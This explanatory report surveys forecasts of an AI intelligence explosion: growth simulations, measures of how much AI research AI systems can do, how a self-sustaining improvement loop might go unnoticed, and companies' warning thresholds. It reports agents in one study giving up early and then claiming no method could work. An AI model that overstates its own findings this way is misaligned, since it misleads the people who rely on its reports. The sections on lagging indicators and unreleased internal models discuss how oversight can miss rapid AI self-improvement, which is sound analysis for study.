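The simulation uses the growth equation described earlier and runs it many times with different inputs.

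| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in pace from doubling the number of AI researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

Each time the software doubles in efficiency, r falls by a fixed amount. It reaches zero when no further efficiency gains are possible, so the loop always ends.

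Forethought measures AI progress in years at the recent rate, and assumes that half of that progress came from software and half from extra compute. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of AI progress require six years of software progress. The table gives the chance of making that much progress within a year or within four months. The last two columns, a check that doesn't come from Forethought, show the chances if the pace jumped by the same range of amounts and then stayed constant, with no feedback.

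| Progress at the recent rate | In a year | In four months | In a year, no feedback | In four months, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% | 60% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% | 17% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely changes the one-year figures, presumably because the runs that speed up offset those that slow down. It matters much more for short bursts. The 57% therefore depends mostly on a guess about the immediate jump.

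Forethought has some basis for its estimate of that jump, but the evidence is thin. Five AI researchers estimated that AI progress overall would speed up by 2 to 20 times, with a typical answer of 5, which would mean about 10 for software alone. A simple economic model gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

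The economic model also assumes that research labour and experiment compute are on the borderline between substitutes and complements. If they are complements, the jump may be much smaller. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort, which would put the jump at the bottom of Forethought's range. This assumption about substitutability is the main difference between Forethought and people who expect a short-lived burst. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

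The starting value of r is also a judgement, because Forethought reaches it through a chain of adjustments like those described earlier. The median case starts at 1.2, so close to the threshold of 1 that a slightly different adjustment anywhere in the chain would make progress slow from the start instead of speeding up first.

OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, which could reason through hard problems in mathematics and programming. Forethought uses a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for what six more years of progress might do for a company running 30,000 expert-level AI researchers. The company could then run 30 million, each four times as fast as before and much more capable than the best human experts. If software progress ran at eight times its old pace, this would take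 a year and a half.

Forethought tried two variations. In one, the company has to keep shortening its training runs as research speeds up, and the results hardly change. In the other, AI takes over the research gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. But Forethought also used more generous inputs for r and the room for improvement there, so the rise doesn't show that a gradual start makes such fast progress more likely.

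The simulation reaches Yudkowsky's timescale when all four inputs are at their high end. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so a 32-fold jump cuts the first doubling to about three days. Later doublings are shorter, and most of the 16 years of progress fits into roughly two weeks. However, few runs combine these extreme values, and none can go beyond 16 years of progress. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require either a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency or a new kind of AI that progresses without large increases in effective compute. It considers the second route more likely, but its smooth equations can't represent that route. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is nearer the fast end. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median.

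### The shortest useful loop

Most of these simulations use smooth equations, in which every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but real loops run in steps. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time and shows that it determines how extreme the growth can get.

If each generation takes a fixed time, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so the total stays finite, however large the steps become. Ability can reach infinity by some date, as it does in Solomonoff's equations, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit before that date. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because training and testing a new system will always take some minimum time.

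To see how a minimum time per generation affects the speed of the transition, suppose that each generation is twice as capable as the last. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, until the time per generation reaches the minimum.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 1 month | Minimum of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times as capable | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |
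| 1,000 times | 39 months | 40 months | 48 months |
| 1 million times | 40 months | 50 months | 78 months |
| Final pace | Infinite at 40 months | Doubles every month | Doubles every 3 months |

All three loops are identical for the first two and a half years. After that, the loop with a three-month minimum settles at only four times the old rate of progress. The loop with a one-month minimum never becomes infinite either, but its abilities grow about 4,000-fold a year, which is an explosion by any ordinary standard.

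A self-improvement loop can also level off. If each gain is half the last, the total gain approaches a limit, and shorter generations only bring the system close to that limit sooner.

Ord considers a combination of these patterns plausible, in which progress starts at the human pace and speeds up as AI shortens the generations. It then grows at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. The limit needn't be perfect intelligence, since a shortage of data or the weaknesses of neural networks could stop progress much earlier.

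Whether Yudkowsky or the slower forecasts are right therefore depends mainly on which loops keep producing improvements. A successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades to develop, and better pretraining takes months, but an AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, in seconds. An explosion within hours would have to rely on loops as fast as scaffold redesign. Ord expects those loops to run out of improvements quickly while the model inside the scaffold stays the same, and the record of agents that rewrite their own code suggests the same. Much of this objection would no longer apply if models could learn continuously, without long training runs.

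### When the clock starts

These forecasts measure different intervals, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | An AI begins to improve itself quickly | It is far more intelligent than anything else | Hours to weeks |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output begins to double in four years | World output doubles in one year | Several years |
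| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | AI is far better at nearly all of them | Under a year |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI does all AI research | No fixed end point | About 60% for 3 years' progress in one |

None of the estimates predicts the year human-level AI will arrive, and a forecast of that year wouldn't tell us how fast the transition would be. Suppose one person expects human-level AI in 2030 and far superhuman AI ten years later, while another expects human-level AI in 2045 and far superhuman AI three months later. The second person has the longer timeline but expects a transition forty times as fast, which would leave much less time to react.

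The arrival date of human-level AI is still connected to the speed of the climb to it. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the gap before it is smaller. Companies are then also using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs, so they can cross much of the gap just by using more chips. By this reasoning, someone who comes to expect human-level AI sooner should usually expect a faster climb to it as well.

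## How much of AI research can AI systems do?

Forethought's timeline starts when AI does all AI research. A human-level system could do that by definition, so the second premise of the bootstrap argument holds. How close existing systems are to human level varies across the different parts of AI research.

A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks, and judges what the result means. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this work into six phases and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI does most of the task, but a person still supervises and approves the result. The ratings are subjective, but a list like this shows which parts of the job a test leaves out. Most tests cover coding and running experiments, but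 not choosing the question or judging whether the answer is good.

### Tasks measured in hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That makes *k* about 0.6, and the curve then gives these chances:

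| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

So a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails one in five tasks that take a person just over an hour. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and failures were independent, the model would complete all ten only 11% of the time unless somebody caught its mistakes.

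The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, and that the people METR timed had no background in the project. An eight-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire eight hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

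GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023. By early 2026, models were doing so well that METR could no longer measure their horizons properly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of tasks that the models fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability stopped, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had just doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but they still made up only 31 of its 228 tasks (METR, 2026). In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the chart could still show that new models were better, but not by how much.

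Tenfold increases on the time-horizon scale also aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks lasting 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes in December 2024, so the growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale.

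### Writing code and fixing it

AI has taken over most of the coding in AI research and is starting to take over debugging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

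That is one success that the company chose to publish, but its broader figures are consistent with it. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so the percentages may be inaccurate, but only a large change in the judge's errors could explain the whole rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a sign of progress that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several OpenAI teams set up to help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

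However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, though it can take them hours or days.

### Experiments with a score to beat

AI systems now run experiments very well when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. This ability is recent. RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, gave agents and human experts seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the people when both had two hours for each problem, but the agents gained little from extra time. The people were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high with 32 hours in total.

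Anthropic gives each new model a similar test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Speedups multiply, so a 52-fold speedup is nearly three fourfold speedups in a row, and a person with a few weeks might find several of those too.

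The size of such a gain depends heavily on how wasteful the original code is, as Anthropic itself cautions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has tested models on much less wasteful code, from the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model in the least time, and since May 2024 they have cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a recent record as their starting point and let each spend up to $10,000 a run. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

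Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain is equivalent to about three days of expert work, since METR estimates that volunteers put in about 16 hours for each 1%, most of it on ideas that fail. METR also compares costs using the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. A model is better value than a person below that budget and worse value above it. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These estimates are rather uncertain, but they suggest that the best of these models would improve the speedrun more than a person would on a budget of $1,000, and less on a budget of $10,000.

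Anthropic's most impressive result of this kind concerns an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with one another.

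The agents did real research on a problem people care about, and they beat the people by a wide margin. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore class this work with experiments a computer can score, where the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again.

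### A question from an unpublished paper

Much research has no such number. Some teams have tested AI systems on this kind of work by sending AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, reviewers at a workshop scored one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence. A team can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half the papers accepted in the first.

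Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answer. They then asked researchers who had written each paper to review what the agent wrote. These reviewers were better judges because they had spent months on the same question. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles its training data.

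For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and the open web. It did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a finished paper. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. This surprised the research team, since nine of the eleven colleagues who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

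The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents handled failed experiments badly. In the data-detection project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It had tested them on artificial data, which was too little to rule anything out, but it still argued that no method of that kind could work. In the other project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

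An AI reviewer with access only to the draft also warned the agents of many of the objections that the human experts made later, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had rated an early draft favorably. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

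Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. A newer model might do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest system, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it would do in advanced AI research.

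### Choosing the next step

The agents' main weakness was in deciding what to do next, and Anthropic has tried to measure that ability. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to go in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, about five months later, won 64%.

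In these cases, the person had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were weak, a model with both rates would make the better suggestion about 31% of the time. It could still be valuable as a second opinion, but the researcher would have to judge which suggestions to follow.

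METR has also added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. It published the new evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

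AI systems do show some judgement, though. In TasteVal, the best model designed experiments more than twice as efficiently as the best human attempt, and Chan and colleagues cite work in which models were more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. In both cases somebody had already decided what success meant, but a model designing an evaluation from scratch has to decide that for itself.

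### An automated intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because a person has to define the task and direct the work, the claim is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found.

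The interns also need a lot of supervision. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Researchers may also have intervened just because they had a new idea.

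This looks much worse than METR's horizons, which Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues are misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to show that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work, and that at 80% success OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. We should expect some of the gap in level, because METR's eight hours are the time a newcomer would take on a tidy, self-contained problem. But measuring hours differently wouldn't by itself explain slower growth. If Naam is right about the growth rate, forecasts that extend METR's trend will be too early for real research.

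OpenAI has also classified its agents' work by Epoch AI's six phases. In January, most of the tokens went into research code. By August, every category had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Tokens are an imperfect measure, since deciding on a project takes far fewer words than programming it. Still, OpenAI states that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what to scale up.

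OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. These extrapolations could be right, but progress on tasks with clear scores is only indirect evidence about projects without clear scores.

### What the loop would still need people for

AI systems therefore reach human level at different times for different research skills. It isn't useful to call a model human-level on average if it writes code many times faster than its engineers but can't tell when a project has failed, because a project needs both abilities. By the time AI systems match people at the step AI does worst, they will probably be far better than people at the others. The first system able to do every step would then contribute much more than one extra good researcher, although its owner would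 already have had most of the benefit of AI coding from earlier systems.

Self-improving AI wouldn't have to take over every research task that people do now. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems may not need memos summarising results if they have other ways to share what they know. Self-improvement may not need much originality either. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind. If most of it is, AI could speed up research a great deal, but it would still need people to choose the direction.

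Whether they can leave depends most on how well AI systems can judge results. A system that chose questions badly but judged the answers well could try many questions and keep the best results, if it had enough compute for the experiments. More attempts wouldn't make up for poor judgement, because they would just produce more papers like the two that the researchers rejected. A reliable AI judge would also provide the score that open-ended research lacks, so developers could train models on it as they already do for mathematics.

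The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment never accepted a bad paper, but this doesn't show that it is such a judge, because it only saw bad papers. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. A better test would be to mix in the papers that the human authors wrote and see whether the AI can pick them out.

A research loop without people would also have to detect when its score was no longer a reliable measure of progress. Amazon's agents did this only with rules that people had written.

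## How soon would the transition show itself?

A self-improvement loop could become strong enough to sustain itself months before anyone can measure faster progress, and the public might not hear about it until months after that. Suppose a company's loop passes that point in January. Its models begin to improve faster in the spring, its analysts are sure of the change by autumn, and outsiders learn of it in winter. The dates are only an example, but each delay has a cause, and we can roughly estimate how long some of the delays would last.

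### When improvements start to multiply

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the starting point with a number much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Improvements in research ability multiply if each one leads, through better research, to more than one further improvement of the same size. The reproduction number is

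R = χ·a ÷ h

- *a* is the recursive gain, or how much an increase in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives the company's development process. Some of it disappears when AI-written code fails its tests, waits for a reviewer or never reaches the next model.
- *h* is hardening, or how quickly further progress gets more difficult as the AI improves.

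If R is above 1, the loop sustains itself. When AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, R equals r, the returns to research effort. Burtsev's version also covers the period when people still do part of the work.

Suppose *a* is 1.2 and *h* is 0.9. If half the gain survives, R is 0.67 and improvements die away. If the company then speeds up its code reviews so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.07 and improvements multiply. The company hasn't built a new model, so no test of its models' abilities would reveal the change.

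The loop is also hard to notice at first because it starts slowly. An improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it helps with the next one. Burtsev follows a small extra improvement, *ξ*, such as a lucky discovery that puts the company slightly ahead of its usual path:

dξ/dt = −v·h·ξ(t) + v·χ·a·ξ(t − τ)

Here *v* is the current speed of progress and τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement adds to research ability. Hardening shrinks the lead, while improvements made a time τ earlier increase it. The table shows how long the lead takes to double if *v·h* is 1 per year.

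| R | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.9 years | 10.7 years |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 16 months |

A self-improvement loop with an R of 1.1 would look like ordinary progress for years. At a real company, R wouldn't stay at 1.1 for a decade, because each new model changes it, but progress would still look ordinary in the months just after the transition began.

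Extra chips or researchers increase *v*, which makes everything happen faster but doesn't change R in this model. A company can therefore make very fast progress with a loop that would fade on its own, while another company's progress looks unremarkable even though its loop is self-sustaining. The delay also limits how fast the lead can grow. At an R of 2, it can't double faster than once per delay, however many researchers the company adds.

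An audit of a single company could miss the onset. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers, tools and departing staff. Together they have an R of 1.1, so improvements multiply across the pair, but an auditor who examined either company alone would find a loop that fades. A loop can also start and stop before anyone notices, if further improvements become harder to find quickly enough to offset the gain.

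Burtsev offers all this as a theory, not a forecast, and nobody has published measurements of the gain and the hardening at a real company. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Symptoms and fire alarms

Vinge thought in 1993 that people would see signs as the transition approached. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon seem commonplace. But he expected the decisive event to surprise everyone, perhaps even the researchers, who would believe they had only been adjusting some parameters.

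These symptoms are too general to predict when the transition will happen. Automation has been moving into skilled work for decades, and the internet sped up the spread of ideas without AI. The same symptoms would appear before either a forty-year transition or a forty-day one.

Yudkowsky (2017) went further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that no event before human-level AI would make people agree that it was close. His main analogy was an experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only one in ten did. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving the room socially acceptable, even for people who had already noticed the smoke. Yudkowsky expected plenty of signs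 that AI was close, but none that would make it socially acceptable to act on them. Inventors often can't tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often respond to dangers without any alarm, because evidence and open discussion gradually change their minds. Events in November 2026 partly support her. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, many people began to expect human-level AI sooner because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But their surprise at the finding surprised thezvi, since the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Many observers had apparently waited for a source they could respectably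 cite, as Yudkowsky expected people to do.

His argument also allows for people to create an alarm by agreeing in advance on a measurement that would count as one. The measurement would have to change soon enough, and the change would have to have few other explanations.

### A change of pace on a noisy chart

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. If the best score had been rising 15 points a year and the rate doubled to 30, the gap between the score and its old trend would grow by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month.

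Individual models also land above or below the trend, because some are larger than others or happen to suit the benchmarks. If this scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points, a model would land at least 4 points above the old line by chance only about once in 44 times. The faster trend gets 4 points above the old line in a little over three months, which is about when a single result begins to stand out.

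By then we can be fairly sure that something has happened, but not that progress is still faster than before. A company might have trained one unusually large model and then gone back to its old pace. The table compares a doubled rate with a single jump of 5 points.

| Months since the change | Points above the old line, rate doubled | Points above the old line, one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
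| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 |

After four months the two cases are identical. To tell them apart, an analyst has to check whether the gap keeps growing. If the company finishes a model every two months, there are three results by month six, and the usual statistical test for a growing gap has only about a 40% chance of detecting a real doubling. By month eight there are four results, and the chance is about 80%.

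This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the analyst knows exactly when the change began. In practice, people choose the date where the line on the chart seems to bend and then test for a change at that date, which makes chance variation look like a trend. Models may also be too closely related to count as separate results. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models suspects that two of the unreleased ones are versions of public models already on it. The user finds that a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration also fits the chart quite well.

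Smaller changes take much longer to see. If the rate rises by a quarter instead of doubling, the index pulls ahead of the old trend line by only 0.31 points a month and takes almost 13 months to get 4 points ahead. An acceleration that builds up gradually could therefore be indistinguishable from noise for its first year.

### Which numbers move first

An index measures finished models, so it moves late. Some of the figures companies have about how they do their research change much earlier. The table ranks six proposed indicators by how early they move. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has yet watched a whole transition.

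| Indicator | When it moves | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Long before faster progress | Very easily: it counts quantity and can't go above 100% |
| Staff-reported uplift | Early | Very easily: people judge their own speed badly |
| Share of research led by AI | Early | Fairly easily: somebody has to define and rate "leading" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | As progress speeds up | Fairly easily: the figure varies with the task and the scale |
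| Slope of a capability index | About three to eight months after a doubling | Less easily, but it doesn't show the cause |
| Revenue | Later still | Very easily: prices, market shares and chip supply all affect it |

At Anthropic, the change showed first in code. The amount of code each engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code that Claude writes is also becoming less useful as an indicator, because it is already above 80% and can grow by at most another quarter, however much the company's research speeds up.

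Staff reports of productivity are an early sign because people notice at once when a new tool helps them. But The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while METR estimates that the company's progress has only doubled. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who finishes a task 12 times as fast may have to wait for an experiment or spend the saved time on work that was not worth doing before. So a rise in reported productivity is a reason to look for faster progress, but it is a poor estimate of how much faster progress has become.

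The share of research that AI leads is harder to inflate with trivial work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its work on Epoch AI's scale. The share rated "leads", or 4 out of 5, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, so this share can rise well before research speeds up much. It also leaves out much of AI's help, because AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, and collaboration can save a lot of time too.

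The company used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method lets other laboratories publish comparable figures. A more generous rater could raise the share even if the research hadn't changed. The best protection against this is to keep the rater and a sample of old records fixed, and to re-rate the sample whenever the method changes.

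Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what the loop is supposed to improve. Before training its next large model, a company can use small training runs to measure how much compute it needs to reach a fixed score. But as Tadepalli's four estimates showed, the figure depends heavily on what you count, so a company would have to choose one measure and use it consistently.

Of the six, an index slope best shows that models are improving faster, as long as the benchmarks represent the abilities people care about. METR warned that the acceleration it found might be limited to "well-specified tasks" that a computer can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). A steeper slope also has many possible causes, including larger training runs, new data and a good year for hiring.

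Revenue could even fall as AI improves. Todd points out that competition can push prices far below what a model is worth to its users. And if a company decided that its AI researchers were more valuable than its customers, it would shift chips from customers to research, so its sales would stall just as the self-improvement loop was speeding up.

None of the six directly measures R. To measure it, a company would need to know, over several generations of models, how much each model raises research productivity and how much harder the remaining problems have become. It could get some of this information by repeating a fixed set of research tasks with every new model and recording the resources they take. It could also hold the model fixed and record how much effort each further gain in efficiency takes.

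Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report indicators in a standard form to governments and outside auditors. To detect onset, they would include AI's share of research contributions and the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI labour, because better estimates of r depend on it. The budget split wouldn't signal onset, but it would help people decide how worried to be about a change in either of the other two indicators.

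Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify which indicators to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose which ones and when. A company could stop publishing an indicator when it became alarming, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary change of method.

### What stays inside the company

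A company has good reason to use its best model on its own research before releasing it. Internal use can start as soon as training ends, while a public release requires more safety testing and enough chips to serve customers. Anthropic finished training a system known as Model 2 in July 2026 and had still not released it when METR published its assessment in November.

METR's regular tests don't close this gap, because the update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. The scores of the internal models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one large step with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, though thezvi grants that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

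In the detection example, a four-month wait between training and release would mean that outsiders could be fairly sure only in month twelve, instead of month eight. The same delay also hides more progress as research speeds up. At twice the old speed, four months of research produces as much progress as eight months did before.

Giving outside evaluators access to a company solves only part of the problem. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

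Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that an explanation of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for methods but less persuasive for figures such as the size of the speed-up, which competitors can't copy. Confidential reports to a government or an auditor would avoid much of the conflict, though the public would have to trust whoever read them.

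### Lines drawn in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down levels of AI research ability that should trigger stronger precautions. These are the closest thing so far to a warning sign agreed on in advance.

Anthropic changed its threshold in July 2026. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the new definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". AI must cause the doubling, so an acceleration that came from buying more chips wouldn't count. By the time it reaches the line, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

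This definition requires two estimates that nobody can make precisely. The first is how fast progress would have been without AI. If AI was already making research 10% faster during the comparison period, a measured acceleration of 1.9 means that progress is now about 2.1 times the rate without AI. The second is how much of the acceleration AI caused. If progress has doubled but AI accounts for only 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Two careful analysts could therefore agree on all the measurements and disagree about whether the company meets the definition.

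The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of "Critical" is an AI agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

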